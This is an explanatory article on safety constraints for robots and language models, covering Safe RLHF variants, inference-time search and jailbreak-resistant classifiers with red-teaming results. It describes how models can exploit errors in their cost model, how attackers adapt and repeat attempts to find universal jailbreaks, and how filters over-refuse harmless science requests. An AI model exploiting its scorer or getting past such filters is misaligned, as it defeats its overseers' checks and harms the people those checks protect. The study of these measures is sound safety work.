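A more serious difficulty is that a strict limit may be impossible to meet, because at some step every available action may exceed it. Randomness can also make a limit impossible to meet. If engineers model gusts of wind with a bell curve, which has no largest value, every flight has some chance that a gust will throw the drone into a wall, so no policy can avoid collisions almost surely.

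In that situation, an infinite penalty gives every policy the same infinitely bad score, so a drone that crashes once in a million flights scores no better than one that crashes every time. The engineers could assume a maximum strength for gusts, which makes the limit achievable but leaves the risk that a gust will exceed that maximum. They could also use a chance constraint, which lets them accept a small probability of collision and try to reduce it.

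### Chance constraints on real robots

Mestres and colleagues trained their robots with chance constraints in mind. The training method works like a barrier function, but it restricts changes to the policy instead of the robot's movements. At each update, it takes the change based on reward alone and finds the nearest one that should keep the constraint satisfied. If the current policy is well within the limit, the update can move it closer to the limit, and if the policy is over the limit, the update has to bring it back.

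The tests simulated a Unitree G1 humanoid and a small Crazyflie drone. While walking, the humanoid had to keep its base at least 67 centimetres above the ground, limit its tilt and keep its weight over its feet. While squatting, it had to keep its base above 40 centimetres, and while crawling, it had to keep its base and head below 20 centimetres. The drone had to reach changing targets among obstacles, some of which flew towards it. Safety was measured by the share of ten-second episodes with at least one violation, which is much closer than average cost to what a user would want to know.

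On the walking task, the method produced far fewer violations than ordinary PPO, the algorithm it builds on, and eventually earned a comparable reward. On the squatting task, it was safer than CPO and earned more, and it was safer than PPO-Lagrangian with nearly the same reward. PPO with a fixed penalty for unsafe behaviour did about as well when the penalty was the right size, but that size varied by task and was not known in advance. The drone policy kept a low violation rate throughout training. Both robots then ran their policies in the real world without further training, and the real drone avoided the obstacles and stayed inside its arena.

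In their experiments, Mestres and colleagues trained with a stricter limit on average cost, which implies the chance constraint, because scoring each run only as safe or unsafe tended to stall learning. Perhaps this happened because such a score gives so little information.

Their theorem also requires more episodes before each update as the number of adjustable parameters in the policy grows. For a network with 100,000 parameters, a tolerance of 0.1, a 1 in 10,000 chance of a bad estimate and gradient estimates with entries no larger than 1, the formula requires more than 400 million episodes per update. Mestres and colleagues state that their experiments did not meet this requirement, and that they have no tight limits on the errors that PPO's shortcuts introduce. The low violation rates are therefore measurements of particular policies on particular tasks, and they are lower than any the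 theorem could have guaranteed for those policies.

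## What happens when the same constraints are applied to language models?

Developers can train language models with the same constrained methods that researchers use for robots. The prompt and the text written so far make up the state, each new token (a fragment of text) is an action, and an episode is one complete answer. The cost is harder to obtain than it is for robots, because a simulator can count collisions but nothing counts harmful advice automatically. Developers therefore train a cost model, a second neural network that estimates how harmful an answer is, and the limit on cost applies to those estimates.

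### Safe RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way to turn a text predictor into an assistant. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model then learns to write answers that score well. If people give one overall verdict on each pair, they have to weigh helpfulness against safety themselves. Two people comparing clear instructions for making a weapon with a polite refusal might choose differently because one is judging helpfulness and the other safety.

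Safe RLHF, which Josef Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, separates the two judgements. People say which answer is more helpful and, separately, which is more harmful. They also label each answer as safe or unsafe. The helpfulness comparisons train a reward model R, and the harmfulness comparisons and labels train a cost model C. An answer counts as safe if its cost is zero or less. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, write the training problem as

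maximise E[R(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) subject to E[C(x, y)] ≤ 0

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer, and π is the language model that training adjusts. The KL term measures how far π has moved from the starting model π_ref, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving. Without this penalty, the model could learn to produce strange text that happens to score well.

The constraint limits the average cost over the prompts in a dataset and the answers the model samples for them. Dai and colleagues enforce it with a Lagrange multiplier, an adjustable weight on cost that is also used in robot training.

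### How safe answers offset unsafe ones

Costs in Safe RLHF can be negative, so a very safe answer can offset an unsafe one in the average. Peng and colleagues give an example in which a model's answers to two prompts have costs of −10 and +5. The average is −2.5, which satisfies the limit of zero, but the second answer is unsafe. They call this "safety compensation". With the same two costs, a model could answer two thirds of its prompts unsafely and still have an average of exactly zero.

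The scale of the costs makes the problem worse. In the cost model that Peng and colleagues describe, the predicted probability that people will label an answer unsafe is e^C / (1 + e^C), where C is the answer's cost. This probability is 99.3% at a cost of +5, 50% at 0, 0.7% at −5, and about 1 in 22,000 at −10. Lowering an answer's cost from −5 to −10 therefore makes little practical difference, since the answer was almost certainly safe already, but it reduces the average as much as lowering another answer's cost from +5 to 0. Training can thus meet the limit by further lowering the costs of harmless answers.

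Markov's inequality doesn't apply when costs can be negative, so an average cost below zero doesn't limit the share of unsafe answers. If 99% of answers are unsafe with a cost of +0.1 each, and the other 1% have a cost of −1,000 each, the average is about −9.9.

Peng and colleagues found that a language model met a safety limit on average but still gave many unsafe answers. They applied Safe RLHF to Llama3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, after training it to follow instructions. Its average cost fell from 7.51 to −6.92, well below the limit of zero, but only 76.74% of its answers were safe according to the same cost model.

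Once the average cost is below the limit of zero, the multiplier on cost falls, so training puts little pressure on the remaining unsafe answers and can focus on helpfulness. Peng and colleagues tested this by starting from a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half its answers were unsafe. Further training with the average constraint did not make it safer.

### Counting only the positive costs

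Peng and colleagues propose Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), which replaces each cost C with max(C, 0). Safe answers then have a cost of zero, however safe they are, and unsafe answers keep their positive cost. In the two-prompt example, the costs become 0 and 5, with an average of 2.5, so the safe answer can no longer offset the unsafe one.

Rectified costs cannot be negative, so their average is zero only if the original cost is at most zero with probability one. An expected-value constraint on rectified costs is therefore an almost-sure constraint on the original costs, provided the limit is exactly zero.

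During training, RePO divides each batch of answers into safe and unsafe ones. It trains the model to be more helpful on both, and on the unsafe answers it also trains the model to reduce the cost, with a weight λ that grows as violations accumulate. Unlike a Lagrange multiplier, this weight never falls, although Peng and colleagues cap it to keep training stable. They compared RePO with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, a method that trains for helpfulness first and safety second. The table gives their results, including a second test on Alpaca-7B, an instruction-following model with 7 billion parameters.

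| Model and training | Average cost | Safe answers, by the cost model | Safe answers, by GPT-4o | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before safety training | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% | – |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% | −0.71 |
| Alpaca-7B, SACPO | −8.32 | 80.72% | 59.50% | −0.19 |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% | +1.01 |
| Llama3.2-3B, before safety training | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% | – |
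| Llama3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% | −1.20 |
| Llama3.2-3B, SACPO | 4.12 | 53.73% | 24.95% | +2.90 |
| Llama3.2-3B, RePO | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% | +0.16 |

RePO produced the highest share of safe answers on both models, and its helpfulness scores rose slightly. OpenAI's GPT-4o also judged each trained model's answers against those of its starting model. On Llama3.2-3B, it preferred the RePO answer on 65.31% of prompts and the original on 9.50%, compared with 43.99% and 23.06% for Safe RLHF. On Alpaca-7B, it preferred the RePO answer over the original on 67.64% of prompts and the Safe RLHF answer over the original on 50.78%.

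Peng and colleagues regard the comparison with Safe RLHF as a test of rectification itself, but the models they compared also differed in other ways. For Alpaca-7B, they used a Safe RLHF model that Dai and colleagues had already released. For Llama3.2-3B, they trained both models themselves, with different learning rates. RePO also reached a much lower average cost than Safe RLHF on Llama3.2-3B, −12.43 against −6.92. Safe RLHF on Alpaca-7B had an average cost of −12.50 and gave safe answers 90.58% of the time, both similar to RePO's results on Llama3.2-3B. A stricter limit on the average might therefore have produced some of the same improvement. A comparison at equal average cost would show how much rectification adds.

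RePO also fell short of its target of no unsafe answers. By the cost model's own scores, 3.92% of the Alpaca-7B answers and 8.54% of the Llama3.2-3B answers were still unsafe. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that finding a model with no unsafe answers is extremely hard and perhaps impossible. With ordinary sampling, a single possible answer with a positive cost would break the constraint.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) also uses a penalty that applies only above a limit, but it averages the costs first and then rectifies the average, so safe answers can offset unsafe ones. With a limit of zero, costs of −10 and +5 would incur no penalty, because their average is negative. The paper's cost model gives scores between 0 and 1, which limits how much a safe answer can offset but still allows some offsetting. With a limit of 0.5, for example, scores of 0.05 and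 0.9 would incur no penalty, because their average is 0.475.

Pandit and colleagues state that their objective enforces safety "in expectation (not per-sample)". They argue that a constraint on every answer would make training brittle, because the worst answer would dominate it. Their theorem shows that the best solution exceeds the limit on average cost by at most ε if the penalty weight is at least R_max/ε, where R_max is the largest possible reward. The word "certifiable" in the title therefore refers to an average. In practice, they use a fixed, moderate weight chosen without knowing R_max, so the theorem doesn't directly certify that weight.

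### Whose judgement of safety?

GPT-4o rated far fewer answers as safe than the cost model did. For RePO on Llama3.2-3B, GPT-4o rated 68.60% of answers as safe, compared with 91.46% for the cost model. The two scorers also ranked Safe RLHF and SACPO differently on Alpaca-7B, where the cost model rated more Safe RLHF answers as safe and GPT-4o rated more SACPO answers as safe.

One possible reason is that the cost model had also guided the training. A language model trained to lower a score can learn to exploit the scorer's mistakes, and the same scorer will repeat those mistakes in the evaluation. But the difference of 23 percentage points doesn't measure this effect, because the prompts also differed. The cost model scored answers to the test prompts from Safe RLHF's dataset. GPT-4o scored answers to 100 of those prompts and to 418 from other collections, which included hateful requests,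 malicious instructions and misleading questions about physical safety.

GPT-4o's ratings did not isolate safety either, because its instructions were to give higher scores to answers that followed the user's request as well as being harmless. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with a smaller judge, GPT-4o-mini, even though it was asked to rate helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Its two ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for scores from separate reward and cost models. A low safety rating from such a judge may partly reflect an unhelpful answer.

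Cost models make two kinds of error: they score harmless answers as unsafe and harmful answers as safe. Pandit and colleagues give the example of a novelist who asks how a character could pick a lock. The answer says the character can't realistically do it without a lockpick and should call a locksmith or wait. Safe RLHF's cost model scored this answer as unsafe. Pandit and colleagues attribute the error to the model's sensitivity to certain words. Such a model can also miss harmful answers that avoid those words.

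Pandit and colleagues trace another error to how the cost model learns from comparisons. When people compare two safe answers, they must still say which is more harmful, and training raises that answer's cost. Five answers to one prompt give ten possible comparisons but only five safety labels, so the comparisons can outweigh the labels and raise a safe answer's cost above zero. Pandit and colleagues train their own cost model only on the labels.

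Errors in a cost model limit every guarantee that relies on it. For example, a system can almost surely keep each answer's predicted cost at or below zero while 2% of its answers are harmful, because the cost model wrongly gives those answers a negative cost.

### Putting a confidence level on the average

Even if the cost model is right, developers can measure the average only on a finite number of prompts, so their estimate is uncertain. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) present a method called HC-RLHF, which adds a statistical test to account for this uncertainty.

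1. It divides the prompts into a training set and a smaller set for a final safety test.
2. It trains a model with a stricter version of the cost constraint, adding a margin to the estimated average so that the model is more likely to pass the test.
3. It has the model answer the test prompts and calculates an upper confidence bound on the average cost.
4. It returns the model if the bound is within the limit. Otherwise, it returns "No Solution Found".

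The bound comes from Student's t-test. If m test answers have a sample average C̄ and a sample standard deviation s, it is

C̄ + t s / √m

where t depends on the chosen confidence level and the number of answers. With a confidence level of 90%, the procedure has at most a 10% chance of returning a model whose true average cost is above the limit. The guarantee says nothing direct about the share of safe answers.

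Suppose 4,000 test answers have an average cost of −0.3 and a standard deviation of 10. At 90% confidence, the margin is about 0.2, so the upper bound on the average is −0.1 and the model passes a test with a limit of zero. If the costs follow a bell curve, nearly 49% of the answers are unsafe. Testing more prompts would make the estimate of the average more precise but would not make the answers safer.

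The proof assumes that the sample average follows a normal distribution, which is usually a good approximation for a large sample. The approximation may be poor when rare answers have extreme costs, because a sample can miss those answers. Chittepu and colleagues note that a bound based on Hoeffding's inequality avoids this assumption if the costs have known limits. The guarantee also holds only if users send the same mix of prompts after release as in the test, and new jailbreaks would change that mix.

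The limit itself poses a further difficulty. Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model only on comparisons, without the labels for safe and unsafe answers that Dai and colleagues used. Comparisons depend only on differences between costs, so adding 5 to every cost would fit the data equally well, but it would change an average of −3 to +2 and turn a pass into a failure. A limit of zero therefore has no fixed meaning until someone checks which costs correspond to unacceptable answers.

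In 30 experimental runs on a small model, the procedure never produced a model with an average cost above the limit. A procedure that failed 10% of the time would have about a 4% chance of doing this, so the runs support the intended 90% guarantee but not a much stronger one. The group also compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF at five limits, from 0 down to −12, using one run for each. HC-RLHF met all five limits, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, −9 and −12.

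HC-RLHF also did well on individual answers. Across three base models, between 97% and 99% of its answers were safe by the cost model's scores. When GPT-4 compared the harmlessness of answers to 100 prompts, HC-RLHF beat Safe RLHF on 46, lost on 29 and tied on 25. These results describe the models the group trained, and the theorem would have allowed much lower shares of safe answers.

### Comparing whole distributions of cost

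A constraint on the whole distribution of costs could limit rare, severe harm as well as the average. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) uses a constraint of this kind, based on first-order stochastic dominance. A new model counts as safer than a reference model only if its answers are no more likely to exceed any given cost. For example, if 10% of the reference model's answers cost more than 5 and 1% cost more than 20, then at most 10% of the new model's answers may cost more than 5 and at most 1% may cost more than 20.

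Dominance requires the new model's cost to be no higher than the reference model's at every quantile, including the median and the 99th percentile. It also implies that the new model's average cost and its CVaR, the average cost over the worst share of answers, are no higher.

Dominance is a relative guarantee, so if the reference gives a disastrous answer once in 10,000 prompts, the new model may too. The reference in this work is the model before safety training, and only 55% of its answers were safe by the cost model's scores. A model with the same share of safe answers could meet the requirement.

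The training method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), doesn't impose dominance directly. It uses the measure

L = ∫ max(0, Q_ref(q) − Q_new(q)) dq

and requires L to be at least κ, which the researchers set to 10. Q_ref(q) and Q_new(q) are the two models' costs at quantile q, and the integral runs over all quantiles from 0 to 1. L adds up the improvements and counts every deterioration as zero. Chittepu and colleagues therefore warn that it "does not by itself certify" that the new model's costs dominate in the intended direction.

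Suppose every answer from the reference has a cost of 0. The new model's answers have a cost of −20 in 90% of cases and +300 in the other 10%. L is 0.9 × 20 = 18, so the new model satisfies the constraint. But the worst tenth of its answers are far more harmful than the reference's, and the average cost has risen from 0 to 12. RePO would penalise the +300 answers and ignore the −20 answers. L counts the −20 answers and ignores the +300 answers, so very safe answers can again hide unsafe ones.

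To rule this out, one also has to calculate the measure with the two models swapped, which adds up the deteriorations. In the example, this reverse measure is 0.1 × 300 = 30. The new model dominates only if the reverse measure is zero. Chittepu and colleagues prove that the average cost falls by at least κ minus the reverse measure. They report that the reverse measure typically approaches zero late in training, but the constraint doesn't require it to.

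RAD can also give some quantiles more weight. Equal weights give the average cost, while putting all the weight on the top tenth gives CVaR for the worst 10% of answers. The same theorem applies to each weighting, with the same condition about deteriorations.

The researchers trained seven versions of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, with different weightings, and compared them with a Safe RLHF model that had a limit of −10. By the cost model's scores, 93% of the Safe RLHF answers were safe. The CVaR version gave more safe answers (97%) despite a higher average cost, which is the reverse of cancellation. Four other versions scored between 94% and 96%. The version with equal weights scored 92%, and a version that concentrated on costs near a single quantile scored 88%, with wide variation between its three training runs.

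The CVaR version was safer but somewhat less helpful, with the reward model scoring its answers above those of Safe RLHF less than half the time. On HarmBench, a separate set of harmful requests, GPT-4o-mini judged its answers less harmful than those of Safe RLHF in 28.6% of comparisons and more harmful in 24.9%, with ties in the rest. With equal weights, RAD lost slightly more often than it won. These results favour giving extra weight to high costs, but the advantage over Safe RLHF is modest.

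### "Almost surely safe" answers

Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, aim for a much stronger guarantee. Their method, InferenceGuard, leaves the language model unchanged and searches among its possible answers during generation. It adapts budget tracking from Sauté RL, giving each answer a safety budget and subtracting each token's cost from it. They describe "almost surely" as a probability approaching one, although the standard meaning is a probability equal to one.

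Their theorem states that the optimal policy for a modified problem keeps every answer within its budget almost surely. It relies on several premises.

- A safety cost function exists, and "safe" means that an answer's total cost, with any discounting, is within the budget.
- Token costs cannot be negative, so an answer can never regain budget that it has spent.
- An answer that exhausts its budget receives an infinite penalty.
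- An optimal policy exists, and its expected penalty is finite.
- The system follows that policy exactly.

The proof is short and uses the same infinite-penalty argument as Sauté RL. It assumes a finite expected penalty, which already amounts to assuming that the policy avoids unsafe answers. A second theorem shows that the search can use the language model's internal state in place of the text, provided that this state preserves all the relevant costs and transitions.

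The program that Ji and colleagues tested replaces each ideal component with an approximation. Its cost function is a trained model from the Safe RLHF project, and this model may misjudge answers. The program can use a critic, a neural network with about 0.7 billion parameters, to predict whether an unfinished answer will stay within its budget. The critic learned from five sampled answers to each training prompt, and the search treats an unfinished answer as safe if the critic's score is above 0.5. A harmful continuation can therefore pass this check, though a later check of the finished answer may catch it.

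The infinite penalty becomes a large finite number. This probably matters less than it does in Sauté RL, because the search ranks individual candidates. As long as the penalty exceeds every possible task score, any candidate the program scores as safe will rank above any it scores as unsafe.

The limited search is a bigger departure from the theorem. In the main tests, the program generated 128 candidate continuations of 32 tokens each, kept the best quarter and repeated the process for answers of up to 128 tokens. If no candidate looked safe, it tried one more round and then continued with the candidates it had. The algorithm can return an unsafe answer when the search fails because it has no final step to withhold one. A program that replaced every over-budget answer with a fixed, within-budget refusal would always satisfy the constraint, at least as the cost model measures it.

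The costs in the experiments don't match the theory either. The theory assumes that no cost is negative, but the reported average costs include values such as −1.01 and −2.94. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. If token costs can be negative, harmless text can offset harmful text within a single answer. Ji and colleagues used a budget of 10. An opening with a cost of −5 followed by a passage with a cost of 12 would total 7 and stay within that budget, even though the passage alone would exceed it.

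Ji and colleagues tested InferenceGuard on prompts from Safe RLHF's dataset. With Alpaca-7B, the share of answers within the budget rose from 29.47% to 91.04%. With Beaver-7B-v3, which had already had safety training, it rose from 75.89% to 100%. Without the critic, using only the cost model to check unfinished answers, the figures were 88.14% and 99.7%. With the critic, InferenceGuard's search increased the average time for an Alpaca-7B answer from 1.1 seconds to 71 seconds.

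About one in eleven of Alpaca-7B's answers exceeded the budget, so the tested program did not have the theorem's guarantee on those prompts. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns an ideal policy, but it shows that the approximations matter in practice.

The Beaver-7B-v3 result is consistent with an almost-sure guarantee, but also with a failure rate too small for the test to detect. Even if all 3,400 test prompts produced safe answers, a failure rate of nearly 1 in 1,000 would remain plausible. The result also depends on the model's earlier safety training and on the cost model, which guided the search and also scored the answers. It supports the claim that InferenceGuard greatly reduces measured violations on ordinary test prompts, but neither result establishes that the program is almost surely safe.

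The comparisons with other search methods are strong evidence for tracking each answer's budget. On both Alpaca-7B and Beaver-7B-v3, InferenceGuard had a higher, and therefore worse, average cost than the other method but kept more answers within the budget. On Alpaca-7B, choosing the best of 500 complete answers by a weighted sum of helpfulness and cost gave an average cost of −1.44 and kept 54.01% of answers within the budget. InferenceGuard averaged −1.01 and kept 91.04% within the budget. On Beaver-7B-v3, a search with a similar weighted score averaged −4.21 and kept 87.35% within the budget, while InferenceGuard averaged −2.94 and kept all of its answers within the budget.

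Ji and colleagues say their method could in principle extend to jailbreaks, but they leave that to later work and have not yet analysed whether the guarantees would still hold. An attacker can look for prompts on which the cost model is wrong or the search finds no safe answer, so the failure rate on ordinary prompts gives little information about how often such an attack would succeed.

Lagrangian Reward Augmentation (LARA), a more recent method for steering models as they write, returns to a limit on average cost instead of an almost-sure target. Introduced by Chittepu and colleagues in 2026, it scores each answer by its reward minus λ times its cost, and uses a small set of prompts to find the λ at which the average cost meets the limit. The researchers tie this limit to methods that choose among complete answers, and describe LARA as a heuristic for methods that choose token by token.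 In their tests with complete answers, smaller values of λ led to average costs above the limit, while larger values met the limit but gave up more helpfulness than necessary.

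## What does a safety filter's error rate promise?

Training can make a language model less likely to write something harmful, but some harmful answers usually remain possible. A safety filter is a separate check that can block a prompt before it reaches the model or an answer before it reaches the user. Most filters are classifiers, trained models that score each text for how likely it is to be harmful. The filter blocks any text that scores above a threshold chosen by the developer.

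A filter's false-negative rate is the share of harmful texts that it lets through, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it blocks. Lowering the threshold for blocking reduces the false-negative rate but raises the false-positive rate. Suppose a test set holds 100 harmful texts and 100,000 harmless ones. With a threshold of 0.9, a filter might let through 20 of the harmful texts and block 50 of the harmless ones. With a threshold of 0.5, it might let through 5 harmful texts and block 1,000 harmless ones.

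Developers often decide first how many harmless requests they are willing to block. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at the AI company Anthropic set the thresholds for a filter against chemical-weapons requests. They tried many pairs of thresholds, one for prompts and one for answers, and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreak attempts within fixed limits on false positives. For example, the filter could add at most 0.5 percentage points to the refusal rate on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. The researchers set no limit on the false-negative rate, and their search did not provide the statistical guarantee that some calibration methods give for a threshold.

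Anthropic describes a "safety margin" for Claude Fable 5, a model it released in 2026. The margin consists of mostly harmless cybersecurity requests that the filter blocks as a precaution. Anthropic made it wider than for earlier models, accepting more false positives in return for fewer misses.

### From a miss rate to misses per day

The expected number of misses per day is

traffic × share of requests that are harmful × false-negative rate

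Suppose a service handles 10 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. A filter with a false-negative rate of 5% misses 50 of them a day, or about 18,000 a year. If its false-positive rate is 0.05%, it also blocks about 5,000 harmless requests a day, so only 16% of the requests it blocks are harmful.

The share of requests that are harmful matters as much as the miss rate, and it is harder to find out. If 1 request in a million is harmful, the filter in the example misses one every two days. The number of blocked requests doesn't reveal the share, because it excludes the harmful requests that the filter missed. The filter blocks about 5,950 requests a day, and it would block just as many if 2,000 requests were harmful and it missed 1,050 of them.

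The calculation also covers only the traffic that the filter screens. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were off for eleven months of exchanges with contractors. The classifiers' test results do not apply to those exchanges, because the classifiers could not block anything in them.

### What a block rate averages over

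The 2025 filter has two classifiers. One checks the prompt, and the other scores the answer after every token and stops it if the score passes the threshold. Sharma and colleagues trained both on synthetic examples that a language model generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content, the "constitution" of the title.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web post that announced the paper, reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful answers to 86% of 10,000 jailbreak attempts without the classifiers and to 4.4% with them. About 440 attempts therefore still worked with the classifiers in place.

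The 4.4% is an average over attacks that the researchers assembled from published methods, their own testing and various ways of rewriting text, all aimed at ten questions about chemical weapons. A subset of 5,681 attempts used methods absent from the rewriting that produced the training data, which makes the result more convincing. But the set was fixed in advance, so the attacks were not adapted to what this filter blocked. An individual attacker's chance of success may also differ greatly from 4.4%, because repeating one of the 440 successful prompts may produce a harmful answer nearly every time, while repeating one of the other 9,560 may never produce one.

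The measured error rate can depend heavily on the test set. A Claude model with ordinary safety training and no classifiers gave harmful answers to 86% of the synthetic attempts, but to only about 14% of a sample of queries from human testers. The rates differ partly because the researchers had removed synthetic prompts that failed against a model without safety training. The human sample still included such failures, and even a model without safety training gave harmful answers to only 16% of it. The two tests also used different standards for how much detail made an answer harmful.

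*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses the safety of each conversation right after responding. On Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The 78% and 94% are shares of what the stronger classifier caught, so harm that both methods miss does not lower them. The paper also reports that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified, which is direct evidence that detection methods can miss serious harm.

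### Why attackers break the average

A filter's average error rate predicts how often it will fail against an attacker only if the attacker's requests resemble the test set. But attackers choose their inputs. If a filter always misses one kind of request in a thousand, an attacker will look for that kind, even though ordinary users rarely send it.

Attackers can also try again, which by itself raises their chance of succeeding at least once. They also learn something about what the filter catches from each blocked attempt, so later attempts may be more likely to succeed. Once an attack works, others can copy it without repeating the skilled work behind it, which may have taken weeks. This is why Anthropic's proposed severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks includes how many tasks a method works on and how easily an attacker could obtain it.

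Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, put the problem into a short formula. Let α be the probability that an adversary is behind a given use of the system, σ the probability that this adversary gets a forbidden output past the filter, and λ the least harm that such an output causes. If no use has negative harm, then

expected harm per use ≥ α σ λ

This bound does not depend on the filter's average error on ordinary traffic. Suppose one use in a million is adversarial and a forbidden output causes at least a million units of harm. If the adversary succeeds 5% of the time, as the test set might suggest, the bound is 0.05 units of harm per use. If the adversary searches for a weakness and then succeeds 90% of the time, the bound rises to 0.9 units, even though the filter and its test results have not changed.

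Defenders have some advantages that a fixed test leaves out. Repeated attempts can draw attention to an account, and a developer who learns of a successful attack can update the filter. Successful attacks may also make the model less useful. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, measured this on difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% correctly, but only 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. The researchers found the difference between the two attacks worrying because it suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy even less.

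### Thousands of hours of red teaming

Sharma and colleagues therefore also tested an early version of their filter with people trying to defeat it. They were most concerned about universal jailbreaks, methods that work on the great majority of questions in a field, because making a weapon involves many steps. They offered up to $15,000 for one that got answers to ten test questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people actively took part.

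The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). They submitted 113 reports, none of which answered all ten questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Nine reports answered more than six questions to that standard. No report answered more than five questions in about as much detail as an unprotected model would give.

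The 4,720 hours combine the work of many people with different skills, so they don't measure how long one expert with better tools would need. An average over the ten questions would also hide large differences, since four reports contained successful attacks on the hardest question and more than thirty did on the easiest. This early filter refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a real product. The version that added only 0.38 percentage points to refusals went through automated tests, but not those hours of human testing.

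One report initially seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the researchers traced it to a software error that let participants receive up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. They did not count this against the classifier, which is reasonable in a study of classifiers, but an attacker would still have received the text.

To connect these results to real harm, Sharma and colleagues modeled a project with many steps. They assumed that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, because their most successful participant had answered six of the ten questions. With ten independent steps, the chance of getting detailed answers to all ten would be 0.6%. But a universal jailbreak makes the steps succeed together, so multiplying their probabilities gives far too low a figure. The researchers list independence among their simplifying assumptions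 and call the model illustrative.

In February 2025, Anthropic opened a version of the filter to the public for a week. Participants had to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. The company counted 339 participants who passed at least one question, and together they had more than 300,000 chats and spent about 3,700 hours. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants did on the sixth and seventh days, and Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak and another to be a borderline case.

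If the challenge had ended after five days, Anthropic could have truthfully reported that nobody had passed every question, although the filter had the same weaknesses as on the seventh day. The rate of one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours also depends on whose hours are counted, since including everyone who tried the challenge brings the total to more than 10,000 hours. We can't predict from either figure how long a single attacker will take to find a jailbreak.

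Anthropic points out that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader quickly told participants whether an answer was good enough, and the company left the filter unchanged all week. But a real attacker can keep going after the seventh day and has no reason to report what works.

### Vulnerabilities per thousand queries

The 2026 system evaluates each answer together with the conversation that led to it, because harm can be hard to see in either part alone. It screens all traffic with a probe, a classifier that uses the model's internal activations and takes very little compute. The probe passes about 5.5% of exchanges to a second classifier that takes more compute, and the system uses both scores to decide whether to block.

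Cunningham and colleagues compare four systems by the number of high-risk vulnerabilities that testers found. They define a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that gets a system to answer more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Test queries | Vulnerabilities per thousand queries | Share of real traffic refused |
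|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design with separate prompt and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without a probe | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The rate of 0.005 per thousand is the number of working methods testers found, divided by all the queries they sent while searching. It is not the chance that a harmful query gets through, because after a tester finds a working method, further questions may succeed most of the time without adding to the count.

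Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability. That total is also the average time per discovery, but the one they found took 30 hours. The 30-hour figure is more relevant to a planner who wants to know what one determined attacker needs, though one case is weak evidence of how long the next attacker would take.

One discovery is also too few to show that the final system is stronger than the others. At the earliest system's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced 3.7 discoveries on average, but the chance of one or none would still have been about 12% if discoveries were independent. The tests also changed between systems. For the last two, Cunningham and colleagues replaced half of the questions, raised the top reward to $35,000, gave testers sample questions with grading criteria, and let them use the model without access credits. Some of these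 changes probably helped testers find more per query, but the easier access may have led them to send more unsuccessful queries.

The refusal rates are averages too. The 0.05% is the share of all queries that the filter flagged in a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. In January 2026, Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* presented it as a refusal rate on harmless queries, which is a small difference if nearly all traffic is harmless. The post also describes an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%, but the drop from the earlier design's 0.073% in the table is about a third.

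A filter with a low average error rate can still have a higher rate for some users. Sharma and colleagues found their 0.38-percentage-point increase in refusals in a random sample of 5,000 conversations. That is about 19 extra refusals, and the increase was not statistically significant. It was more noticeable on questions about chemistry. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did. A chemist may therefore be refused much more often than the average user.

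### None found and none exists

A claim that no universal jailbreak exists would be a worst-case guarantee, because it covers every possible input. No amount of unsuccessful searching can prove it, including a search in which testers found no universal jailbreak in 1,736 hours.

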